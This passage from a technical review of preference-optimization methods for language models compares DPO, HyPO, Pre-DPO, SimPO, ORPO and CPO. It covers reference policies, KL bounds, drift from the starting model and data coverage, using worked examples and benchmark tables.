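Their numerical example also overstates how protective the weight is. They take an implicit reward of 10, at which 1 − σ(r) is about 0.000045. With β = 0.1, the value they trained with, a reward of 10 requires a log-ratio of 100 nats, so the corrected answer must have become about 10⁴³ times as likely as before. Many answers are too short to gain that much. In a sample of the corrected answers that they kept, the mean perplexity under the original model was 1.60, or roughly 0.47 nats per token. At that rate, an answer of fewer than about 213 tokens could not gain 100 nats even if the model became certain to write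 it.

A milder slowdown comes earlier. The weight halves at 11 nats and reaches a tenth of its starting value at 29. Lin and Han report that the Reward-SFT loss soon approached zero, and a loss of 0.05 corresponds to about 30 nats. Training therefore did slow in their runs, but by then a typical corrected answer had become trillions of times as likely. Over a 500-token answer, 30 nats is only 0.06 nats per token, which may be why other skills survived the change.

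Plain fine-tuning also applies less pressure as an answer's probability nears 1, even without a reference, so the contrast with it is smaller than their account implies. They describe its pressure as constant, even on an answer with a probability of 99%. Its coefficient is always 1, but it multiplies ∇log π_θ, which shrinks as the probability rises toward 1. For a single token, the gradient with respect to the model's score for that token is 1 − p, or 0.01 at 99%.

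SPoT provides a cleaner test, because its two versions differ mainly in whether the weights fade. The first adds −log σ(r) for the corrected answer to −log σ(−r) for the wrong one, which gives each answer its own weight. In DPO the two answers share one weight, and the loss can fall just because the wrong answer's reward drops. Roughly this happened late in the DPO run, when the implicit reward of the corrected answers stopped growing while that of the wrong answers dropped steeply. The second version of SPoT subtracts a running average of the rewards inside both terms, so the weight on the corrected answers does not fade as rewards rise. Lin and Han say this leads to a larger KL divergence from the reference.

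With the shifted weights, the maths score rose by 0.6 points and IFEval fell by 1.0, though it stayed above the original model's score. On GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, the score fell from 49.5 to 46.8, compared with 48.9 before training. Letting the weights fade seems to preserve some performance, but the effect is only a few points on some tests and comes from one training run of each kind. This is weak evidence for the paper's wider claim that a KL-based reward prevents forgetting, which other researchers dispute.

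### When the reference prefers the worse answer

Yuan and colleagues have the opposite complaint, that training on some pairs slows down too soon, which they call premature satisfaction. Suppose the reference margin is −3, so the reference gives the rejected answer the higher probability, and training has raised the policy's margin to −1. With β = 1, the gain of 2 reduces the pair's weight to σ(−2), or 0.119, even though the policy still gives the rejected answer 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one. The finished model writes answers without the reference, so the worse answer remains more likely as long as the policy's own margin is negative.

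The size of the effect depends on β, as in Lin and Han's example. In the main controlled experiment by Yuan and colleagues, β was 0.01, which gives a weight of 0.495 for the same two margins. The margin would have to rise by 200 nats, for instance from −300 to −100, to lower the weight to 0.119.

This could happen on many pairs. Yuan and colleagues computed reference margins for the training pairs of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs, under three versions of Llama-3-8B. A stronger reference helped only somewhat. Even a version already trained with SimPO gave the rejected answer the higher log-probability in about 45% of pairs. Length may explain part of this, because they summed the log-probabilities over tokens, which puts longer answers at a disadvantage.

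The proposed remedy, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces Δ_ref with max{0, Δ_ref}. This changes the loss only when the reference ranks the pair incorrectly, in which case the loss treats the reference as neutral, as a reference-free loss would. In the example, the weight rises from 0.119 to 0.731. The change also lets the policy move further, since a pair with a reference margin of −100 now keeps a weight above 0.5 until the policy's margin has risen by 100 nats.

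One experiment tested the clipping alone by running DPO and HyPO from the same Llama-3-8B checkpoint with the same reference, β and learning rate. The policy gave the preferred answer the higher log-probability in 55.9% of held-out pairs after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 baseline, the length-adjusted win rate was 24.3% after DPO and 28.8% after HyPO.

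The full recipe reached 34.7%, but it also used a SimPO-trained reference and required an extra 10 nats of margin on every pair. Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO with both additions included. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, all four models trained with the full recipe scored below their starting checkpoints, and three of the four scored below their DPO counterparts. The largest drop was from 74.8 to 70.3, compared with 73.5 for the DPO counterpart.

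HyPO also removes some of DPO's protection against wrong labels, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. When the reference correctly favours the rejected answer, DPO's early slowdown limits the damage from the bad label.

### Choosing how soon to slow down

Changing β shifts the point at which training slows on every pair. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* measured the effect in 2024 on two supervised fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral 7B and Tulu 2. The study trained each model on UltraFeedback for three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2 score and the share of validation pairs in which the trained model assigned the preferred answer the higher probability.

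| β | Mistral 7B: score | Mistral 7B: pairs ranked correctly | Tulu 2 7B: score | Tulu 2 7B: pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | Degenerate | 68.0% |

Developers of earlier versions of Mistral 7B and Tulu 2 had used β = 0.1, but both models did better with a smaller β, which holds them less closely to the reference. But the safe range was narrow. Mistral 7B lost almost 4 points when β dropped from 0.01 to 0.005, and Tulu 2's output broke down completely at 0.005.

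Ranking accuracy kept rising as the answers got worse. A small β keeps the weights high until more pairs are in the right order, and HyPO is designed to do the same. But the Tulu 2 model that ranked the most pairs correctly was unusable. Ranking more pairs correctly therefore does not by itself show that a model is better, and the evidence for HyPO is its win rates.

The same study looked for the cause in individual tokens. At a small β, training changed the probabilities of a few tokens enormously, and the study cites differences of 10 nats, a factor of about 22,000. Among frequent tokens, the end-of-response marker fell most in probability, so answers grew longer, by about 75% for the best Mistral model. The DPO weight doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on the total change in log-probability for each response. A gain of 20 nats lowers the weight equally whether it comes from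 one token or from 0.1 nats on each of 200 tokens.

### References that differ from the starting model

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* also trained the two models against stronger references, an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B.

| Reference | Best score when training Mistral 7B | Best score when training Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own copy | 16.25 | 10.46 |
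| Mistral 7B Instruct | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Each model improved with the reference from its own family (Tulu 2 derives from Llama 2) and got worse with the other. With the Mistral reference, Tulu 2 scored lower than before DPO, and at β = 0.1 or less its output degenerated. Llama 3 could serve as a reference for Tulu 2 even though the two divide text into tokens differently, because the loss needs only the total log-probability of each response, which each model can compute with its own tokens.

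The best β with a compatible stronger reference was 1.0, between 50 and 100 times the best value with the model's own copy. This may be because of how the gradient weights each pair. When a stronger model supplies Δ_ref, a pair's weight stays above 0.5 until the policy's margin reaches the stronger model's, then drops below 0.5. The reference margin therefore acts as a target, and a large β concentrates training on the pairs that are still short of it.

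*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) obtains such a reference without a stronger model. It first trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then retrains the original checkpoint with DPO on the same pairs, using the first trained model as the reference. One run in the 2024 study had already used this method with Mistral 7B, whose score rose from 16.24 to 16.75.

In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. In Pre-DPO, a pair's starting weight in the second run depends on how much the first run changed its margin. With β = 0.05, a pair whose margin rose by 40 nats starts with a weight of σ(2), or 0.88, and one whose margin fell by 20 nats starts with σ(−1), or 0.27. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs that proved learnable in the first and less to those that conflicted with the rest.

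Pre-DPO raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate by an average of 2.5 points across four models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. Longer training doesn't explain the gain. When Pan and colleagues gave ordinary DPO a second pass through the data, which takes about as much compute as Pre-DPO, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored 35.2%, against 39.3% with Pre-DPO. They also split a dataset in half and trained a reference on each half. In training on one half, the win rate was 13.9% with the reference trained on the same pairs, 12.9% with the other reference and 11.6% with ordinary DPO. On the other half, all three results were between 13.8% and 14.1%, so it is uncertain whether training the reference on the same pairs helps.

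If the first run failed to correct a pair that the original model ranked wrongly, Pre-DPO tends to give that pair little weight, whereas HyPO gives it more. Both methods still improve benchmark scores, which suggests that which pairs get more weight may matter less than something the methods share, possibly that both keep weights higher for longer. HyPO does so by construction, and Pan and colleagues found higher mean and median weights at the end of Pre-DPO than at the end of DPO.

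A drawback of Pre-DPO is that its reference has already moved away from the starting checkpoint, so a policy that stays close to the reference may still drift far from that checkpoint.

### A bound on the ideal policy, and how training can pass it

Writers who say that DPO keeps a model near its reference can point to a genuine bound. The optimal policy π* scores at least as high on the penalized objective as any other policy, including the reference. The reference pays no penalty, so its score is just its average reward. Hence

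E_π*[r] − β · KL(π*‖π_ref) ≥ E_π_ref[r],

and rearranging gives

KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ Δr/β,

where Δr is the rise in average reward from the reference to π*. In the earlier example with three possible responses and β = 1, the average reward rises from 0.50 to 1.06. The bound is therefore 0.56 nats, and the actual KL is 0.30. Halving β raises the bound to 2.17 and the KL to 1.06.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) use this bound in *Style-Debiased DPO* to explain why preference training should leave a model's stored knowledge largely intact. They assume that knowledge changes at most in proportion to the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is never more than √(KL/2). That distance also cannot exceed 1, so the argument no longer supports their conclusion once the KL passes 2 nats, which is an average of only 0.01 nats per token for a 200-token response.

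The bound also applies only to π*, not to the trained model, which can overshoot the ideal optimum if training continues too long, as Yamamoto and Kawahara note. In the example of the 70% majority, π* has a gain of 8.5 nats on the pair, but training on a dataset with only one label for that pair keeps raising the gain past that value. The fit to that label keeps improving as Δr grows, so Δr/β sets no limit either.

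The experiments in the SD-DPO paper show what may be overshoot. The researchers first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about 265 articles, after which it answered 56.2% of multiple-choice questions about them correctly. They then built 52,582 pairs, each with a reference answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed mainly in style. SD-DPO reverses the labels of those pairs and weights them so that the push towards one style cancels out. All the runs in the table used β = 0.1.

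| Learning rate | DPO: best checkpoint | DPO: final | SD-DPO: best checkpoint | SD-DPO: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 52.8% | 47.0% | 56.6% | 50.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.0% | 54.6% | 59.2% | 58.0% |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.5% | 56.3% | 58.0% | 57.2% |

At the highest learning rate, both methods lost about 6 points between their best checkpoint and the end of training. At the lowest, they lost less than 1. The smaller drops are within the variation between random seeds (a standard deviation of 1.75 points for SD-DPO's best checkpoints), but the 6-point drops are not. The learning rate changed how far training went, but not the ideal optimum or its bound for a given method, because it does not appear in the formula for π*. Yamamoto and Kawahara use the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps as a measure of the total change, and control it by lowering the rate, removing pairs or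 stopping early.

Accuracy is an indirect sign of distance from the reference. In the DPO runs on the full set of pairs, the share of responses with a readable answer fell to between 59% and 84%, so some of the lost accuracy came from broken formatting.

A missing upper limit on the margins cannot be the whole explanation either. Yamamoto and Kawahara saw the same late drop at the highest learning rate with IPO, a variant of DPO that sets a fixed target for the gain on each pair and pushes the margin back if it overshoots. The model's other answers still got worse, even though IPO can reverse changes on the stored pairs.

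## Training without a reference

In DPO, the reference slows training on each stored pair but never moves the model back, so omitting it may seem to lose little. SimPO, ORPO and CPO, all from 2024, train without a reference. They instead use length normalization, a fixed margin or an extra term that raises the probability of preferred answers, none of which depends on the model that training started from.

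### The SimPO loss

Meng and colleagues define the loss of SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) for one pair as

L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in response y.

Dividing a response's log-probability by its length in tokens, |y|, gives an average per token. Without the division, longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities, so training would have to inflate the probability of long text whenever the preferred response was longer. Models that Meng and colleagues trained without the division wrote long, repetitive answers.

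The loss has no KL penalty, so the coefficient β is only a scale here. The main experiments used values of 2.0 and 2.5. For a 200-token response, β = 2 multiplies the summed log-probabilities by 0.01, the same factor as β = 0.01 in DPO.

SimPO's target margin γ sets how far the preferred response must lead before the pair's weight in the gradient falls below one half. For one Mistral 7B model, β was 2 and γ was 1.6, so the required lead was γ/β = 0.8 nats per token, or 160 nats over 200 tokens. In DPO, βΔ_ref has the same role but differs from pair to pair. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes α-DPO, which mixes the two methods and is equivalent to SimPO at α = 0 and DPO at α = 1.

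The main argument for SimPO is that training should match generation, which does not involve the reference. Meng and colleagues looked at the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by implicit reward. In almost half of them, the preferred response still had the lower average log-probability. SimPO removes this discrepancy by using average log-probability as the reward.

The match with generation is only approximate, because the chance of sampling a response depends on the sum of its token log-probabilities. As in DPO with a small β, better ranking did not guarantee better answers. When Meng and colleagues raised γ, the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly kept growing, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell.

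*REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) argues that length normalization may also let training lower the score of rejected answers by cutting them short, because two base models gave longer responses a higher average log-probability per token. The stored answers have fixed lengths, so training would have to do this by raising the probability of stopping partway through them. SimPO does not shorten answers in general. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, its answers on AlpacaEval 2 were twice as long as the starting model's in one setup and 5% shorter in another.

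### The likelihood terms in ORPO and CPO

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, merged supervised fine-tuning and preference training into a single stage, which leaves no SFT checkpoint to serve as a reference. Their loss (the name stands for odds ratio preference optimization) is

L = −log p(y_w) − λ · log σ( log[ p(y_w)/(1−p(y_w)) ] − log[ p(y_l)/(1−p(y_l)) ] ),

where p(y) is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answer. Hong and colleagues had seen that such fine-tuning also made rejected answers more likely, and they added the second term to counter this. It is a mild correction. If p is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the first term is 0.69, and with λ = 0.1, their setting for Mistral 7B, the second is 0.05.

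Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, developed CPO for machine translation. Its loss is

L = −log σ( β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x) ) − log π_θ(y_w|x).

The first term is the DPO loss with Δ_ref set to zero. Xu and colleagues derive the second term from a limit on KL(π_w‖π_θ), where π_w is the distribution of preferred translations. This KL equals a constant minus the average of log π_θ over the preferred translations, so raising their likelihood lowers it. The second term therefore anchors the policy to the source of the preferred translations rather than to a reference policy. Each preferred translation was the best of three versions, one each by GPT-4, the starting model and a human translator.

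On translation from English, one automatic quality score rose from 82.7 to 85.7 with CPO and fell to 82.1 with DPO. Removing either the preference term or the likelihood term from CPO's loss lowered its scores. Xu and colleagues also report that adding the likelihood term to DPO improved it significantly, so part of CPO's lead may come from that term rather than from dropping the reference.

### Benchmark scores with and without a reference

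SimPO's reputation is based largely on 2024 experiments by Meng and colleagues. The table gives the length-adjusted win rates from those experiments on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 8.4 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT | 6.2 | 18.2 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
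| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 28.5 | 44.7 |

Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 72.4% when trained with SimPO, compared with 67.8% when trained with DPO. In September 2024, the SimPO version ranked first among models under 10 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better answer.

SimPO differs from DPO in more than the missing reference, and further runs by Meng and colleagues partly separate the effects of these changes. On the Mistral 7B SFT model, adding length normalization to DPO while keeping the reference raised its score from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost as high as SimPO's. Removing length normalization from SimPO lowered its score to 11.9%, well below DPO's. Length normalization therefore explains most of SimPO's lead on that model. On Mistral 7B Instruct, however, adding it lowered DPO's score from 26.8% to 21.7%, so it does not explain SimPO's lead there.

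*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* reports a cleaner test, which removed the reference from DPO without replacing it. Mistral 7B's best score without the reference was 12.84, compared with 16.25 for ordinary DPO. Its answers averaged 745 tokens, compared with 359 under ordinary DPO and 205 before training.

The best β without the reference was 100, ten thousand times the best value with it. The study suggests that the higher entropy (a more even spread of probability) helps prevent degeneration. With β this large, a lead of only 0.05 nats for the preferred response also reduces a pair's weight to 0.007, so training on a pair stops almost as soon as the policy ranks it correctly.

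The same study reversed ORPO's reported lead over DPO. Hong and colleagues had reported an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 12.2% for their best Mistral 7B model, against 11.0% for Zephyr, a DPO-trained model from the same family. On the length-adjusted version of the test, ORPO scored 14.7 and Zephyr, trained with β = 0.1, scored 13.4, but the study's own DPO model with β = 0.01 beat both. SimPO's lead is harder to attribute to a poor choice of β, because Meng and colleagues included β = 0.01 in their search for the best DPO settings.

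In a 2026 comparison by Yuan and colleagues, SimPO again outperformed DPO, 30.7% to 24.3%, on a Llama 3 8B SFT model. TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training, reached 31.8%. HyPO scored higher still, but it used a SimPO model as its reference.

The efficiency argument for training without a reference has also weakened. Xu and colleagues write that DPO needs twice the memory and processing time, but Meng and colleagues measured much smaller savings from dropping the reference. Caching the reference's outputs provides the same memory saving without dropping it.

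### A uniform reference and maximum entropy

Dropping Δ_ref amounts to giving every possible response the same reference probability, u. The formula for the optimal policy then becomes

π*(y|x) = u · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Σ_y′ u · exp(r(x,y′)/β) = exp(r(x,y)/β) / Σ_y′ exp(r(x,y′)/β).

The constant u cancels, which leaves π* proportional to exp(r/β), so π* no longer depends on the base model. Two responses with equal rewards get equal probabilities, even if the base model assigned them different ones.

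*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* proves that this loss corresponds to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, whose objective is

maximize E_π[ r(x,y) ] + β · H(π), with H(π) = −E_π[ log π(y|x) ].

The entropy H is high when a policy spreads its probability over many responses. The proof repeats the derivation of DPO without π_ref. The optimum is the π* above, so the reward is r = β log π* + β log Z(x). The β log Z(x) term cancels as before, which leaves the DPO loss without its reference. If there are N possible responses, the KL divergence from a uniform reference is log N − H(π), so penalizing that divergence is the same as rewarding entropy.

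Xu and colleagues give a different justification for dropping the reference. They prove that the reference-free loss is, up to a constant, an upper bound on a DPO loss whose reference is π_w, the ideal policy behind the preferred answers. Lowering the bound therefore limits how large that DPO loss can be, but doesn't guarantee that the trained model stays close to the starting model.

A uniform distribution over responses is a poor reference because it puts nearly all its probability on gibberish. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about e^2300 strings of 200 tokens. Even if e^200 of them were sensible, the optimal policy would give them half the probability only if their reward exceeded that of the gibberish by about 2,100β. With β = 0.1, that gap is 210, whereas a gap of 3 is enough for judges to prefer one response 95% of the time. Preference datasets contain almost no gibberish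 from which to learn such a large gap, so a run that reached the optimum could produce a useless model.

The exact equivalence proof covers reference-free DPO but not SimPO in general, because SimPO normalizes by response length. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, obtain the SimPO loss by replacing β with β/|y| and adding γ, and they describe both steps as empirical additions that do not follow from the derivation. With β/|y|, the leftover constant becomes (β/|y|) · log Z(x), which cancels only when the two responses have the same length.

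If a policy did fit a reward exactly under SimPO's formula with γ = 0, its probabilities would be

π(y|x) = exp( |y| · (r(x,y) − c(x)) / β ),

where c(x) is whatever constant makes them add up to 1. The reward then determines the average log-probability per token instead of the log-probability of the whole response. The base model is still absent.

### An anchored and an unanchored optimum

A small example shows the effect of omitting the factor π_ref. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is correct, B is wrong, and C is correct but in a language the user did not ask for. The judges look only at correctness. With β = 1, the two optima are as follows.

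| | A | B | C | Reverse KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Reference | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Optimum with the reference | 80% | 20% | 0.13% | 0.09 nats |
| Optimum without the reference | 42% | 16% | 42% | 2.3 nats |

With the reference, A remains 600 times as likely as C because their equal rewards scale both probabilities by the same factor. Without it, the probability of C rises more than 400-fold, although the judges' preferences gave no reason for this change. The only information about which language to use was the base model's higher probability for A, and the optimum without the reference discards it.

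Raising β does not solve the problem, because in the unanchored case it moves the optimum towards a probability of one third for each response, not towards the reference as it does in the anchored case. The reverse KL from the reference therefore falls only to about 1.7 nats, however large β becomes.

The same thing can happen gradually during training. Suppose half the votes in the dataset are for A over C and half are for C over A. DPO starts with a weight of 0.5 on each vote, so the two sides cancel and A stays 600 times as likely as C. Reference-free DPO starts with a margin of log 600, or 6.4 nats, in favour of A. With β = 1, the votes for A get a weight of 1/601 and the votes for C get 600/601. Training therefore raises C relative to A until the two are equally likely.

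### What keeps a trained model near its start

Real runs usually stop long before reaching such an optimum. They start from a competent model and take a limited number of small steps. Meng and colleagues attribute SimPO's low measured KL to a small learning rate, varied data and language models' natural robustness against forgetting. The table groups the usual restraints by their effect on drift from the starting model.

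| Restraint | Does it bound drift? |
|---|---|
| Starting from a good model | No, it only determines where the drift begins |
| Small learning rate | No, it slows the drift |
| Few steps | Yes, as a stopping rule, but the size of the bound in nats is unknown |
| Varied data | No, it makes some harmful changes raise the loss |
| Likelihood term on preferred answers | Only relative to the source of those answers, and loosely |

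The learning rate and the number of steps together limit how far the weights can move. In one step, the optimizer changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate. One pass through 61,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes about 480 steps, so at SimPO's lowest peak rate, 3 × 10⁻⁷, each weight can move by only about 0.00014. No simple formula converts this into a KL divergence, and a longer run at the same rate can move the weights further.

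Meng and colleagues retrained their released Llama 3 model at lower learning rates after users complained that it had become worse at maths and general knowledge. They found that the range of safe learning rates can be narrow.

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | School maths | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
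| Learning rate 10⁻⁶ (released model) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ lowered the maths score by almost 20 points, while the chat score kept rising. Gemma 2 lost almost nothing at similar rates, so a setting that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. DPO's reference did not prevent this kind of loss either. In an earlier set of runs that started from the same Llama model, the GSM8K score fell from 68.7 to 50.7 with SimPO and to 49.8 with DPO.

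Çağatan and Akgün saw a sharper difference between the methods when they trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarize forum posts. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is known to work well for DPO on this task, SimPO overoptimized at every margin they tried, including zero. The log-probabilities of the stored responses fell to extreme values, especially at larger margins. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO worked well. They suggest that the learning rate can act as an anchor, but a low rate does not pull the model back toward any particular point.

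Meng and colleagues found that adding a likelihood term to SimPO raised the GSM8K score of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 55.7 to 64.1 but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%. Such a term bounds one kind of drift, because it grows without limit if the policy stops producing the preferred answers, but it is much less sensitive to new behaviour. If a policy gave half its probability to text unlike any preferred answer and shared the other half among the preferred answers in their original proportions, the term would rise by only log 2, or 0.69 nats per response.

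The term's effect also depends on where the preferred answers come from. If the starting model wrote them, the term keeps the policy close to a selection of its own earlier behaviour, but if a stronger model wrote them, the term can itself move the policy away from the starting model.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested SimNPO, a reference-free loss that makes a model forget chosen material by lowering the probability of given responses. The trained models often moved far from the base model and became much less useful, even with a second loss on material they were supposed to retain. SimNPO is probably more prone to drift than SimPO because its main loss has no preferred answers to make more likely.

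The low KL that Meng and colleagues report for SimPO is weaker evidence than it seems. They measured it on preferred responses from a held-out set, which cannot include responses that only the new policy would write. They also acknowledge that without regularization towards a reference, SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

### Entropy in place of a reference in online training

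If SimPO approximates maximum-entropy reinforcement learning on stored data, the same objective might also work when the policy generates new responses during training. Çağatan and Akgün tested this by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts. They used RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the reward of each sampled response with the average reward of the others. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' summaries with reference summaries.

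The runs with a KL penalty used the reward r − β log(π_θ/π_ref), with β = 0.05. The maximum-entropy runs used r − (β/|y|) log π_θ, with β from 0.01 to 0.5. Outcomes depended heavily on the learning rate. "Overoptimized" here means that the policy exploited the reward model instead of writing better summaries.

| Model | KL penalty, rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, rate 10⁻⁷ |
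|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Stable | Overoptimized | Stable |
| Pythia 2.8B | Stable | Overoptimized | Overoptimized |
| Pythia 6.9B | Stable | Overoptimized | Stable |

The entropy bonus was not the reason some runs were stable, since Pythia 1B did about as well with the bonus's coefficient set to zero. Pythia 2.8B failed to beat its SFT checkpoint at any coefficient, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸.

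Çağatan and Akgün attribute the failures to the lack of a restoring force. Suppose the policy gives a 50-token summary a log-probability of −50 and the reference gives it −150. With β = 0.05, the KL penalty subtracts 5 from the summary's reward. The entropy bonus adds 0.05 regardless of the reference's log-probability, because it rewards responses only for being unlikely under the current policy.

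Measurements during training fit this explanation. The KL divergence between successive versions of the policy kept growing in the maximum-entropy runs, including those that seemed to be going well early on, but stayed bounded in runs with a KL penalty. Much tighter limits on the size of each policy update did not fix the problem for Pythia 2.8B.

However, the two regularizers in this comparison differed in strength as well as in kind, because only the entropy term was divided by length. For a 50-token summary, even the largest entropy coefficient changed the reward by only 0.01 per nat, compared with 0.05 for the KL penalty. Each configuration also ran only once, so it is hard to interpret the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable.

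Reversing the sign of the entropy term made the reward favour confident policies. Pythia 1B then trained stably at 10⁻⁶ with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, and at 0.05 it came close to the quality of the KL-penalized runs. This suggests that the entropy bonus had contributed to the instability at that size. For Pythia 2.8B, no coefficient produced a stable improvement with either sign.

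## Responses that the stored pairs do not constrain

A reference-free loss leaves out the starting model, and DPO uses only that model's log-probabilities for the stored responses. A model can generate far more responses than any dataset holds. Training's effect on the others depends on how well the data represent them and on how the network generalizes.

### Support and coverage

A policy's support is the set of responses to which it gives nonzero probability. A response outside the data-generating policy's support never appears in the dataset, however many samples the developers draw.

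Coverage is a matter of degree. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) divide each response's probability under a policy by its probability under the distribution that produced the data. The data distribution covers the policy if this ratio never exceeds a constant C. They mostly assume that the pairs come from the reference, so the ratio is π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Guarantees differ in how many policies the reference has to cover.

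| Condition | Policies that the reference must cover |
|---|---|
| Global coverage | Every policy that the model could become |
| Local coverage | Every policy within a given reverse KL of the reference |
| Single-policy coverage | One policy used for comparison, usually the optimal one |

Global coverage is also called all-policy coverage. According to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), algorithms typically need it when they have no safeguard against overestimating the reward of unfamiliar responses.

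In theory, every language model has full support, because its last step is a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the total, and an exponential is never zero. Global coverage therefore holds too, but with an absurdly large constant C. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 200 tokens, so at least one has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or less. If training could turn the model into one that always writes that string, C is at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

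No finite sample comes close to covering every response a model can produce. Preference datasets usually hold one pair per prompt, and a response with a 10% probability will be missing from both draws about 81% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing a response of probability p at least once, developers need roughly 3/p draws, or 3,000 if p is 0.1%. Individual long responses are far rarer than that, so the small examples below make most sense if each "response" stands for a kind of answer, such as a refusal or an answer in the wrong language.

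### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains a single comparison, in which the judge preferred the first to the second.

| Policy | First | Second | Third | Margin | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | ln 1.25 = 0.22 | 0 |
| A | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | ln 5 = 1.61 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | ln 5 = 1.61 | 1.95 |

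Policies A and B have the same margin and therefore the same DPO loss, 0.22 with β = 1. B gives each of the paired responses a fifteenth of the probability that A gives it, and this common factor cancels in the margin. However, A has sensibly shifted probability from the second response to the first, while B almost always generates a response that no judge has seen.

Any policy with probabilities 5t, t and 1 − 6t has a margin of ln 5 and therefore the same loss, so the third response can have any probability from zero to almost one. The policy closest to the reference among these is (0.736, 0.147, 0.117), with a reverse KL of 0.156, so A is nearly as close as possible.

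According to the formula for the optimal policy with β = 1, A is optimal if the third response has a reward 0.4 lower than the first, and B is optimal if its reward is 4.5 higher. The data are consistent with both because they contain no comparison with the third response.

An exact, current reference, like the one in this example, does not prevent this drift if training uses it only on the stored pairs. The loss never includes the reference's probability for the third response, so recomputing a cache or keeping a live copy in memory would change nothing.

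Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, make the same point about the derivation of DPO. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset:

β · Σ_{y in the pairs} π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

This sum is smallest when each paired response has 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability. If all three responses in the example had equal rewards, there would be no reason to change the policy, yet the best policy under this objective would be (0.18, 0.15, 0.67). The full KL penalty would leave the policy at the reference. Both objectives lead to the same loss, so minimizing it does not determine which one is being optimized.

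A and B have equal losses, but training may not be equally likely to end at each. If each response had its own independently adjustable score, a gradient step would raise the first score, lower the second by the same amount and leave the third unchanged. Starting from the reference, the policy would be at (0.77, 0.15, 0.08), close to A, when the margin reached ln 5. To reach B, training must also raise the third score relative to the other two. That can happen in a neural network, where all responses share the same weights.

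### What coverage guarantees

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail completely without global coverage. Their counterexample has three premises:

1. There are three possible responses, and the reference gives the third a probability of exactly zero.
2. The true reward is bounded.
3. The trained policy's implicit reward is accurate on the reference's own responses, with a mean squared error of at most ε.

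Preference data determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. The third premise favors DPO because Song and colleagues assume that the policy gets this constant right too.

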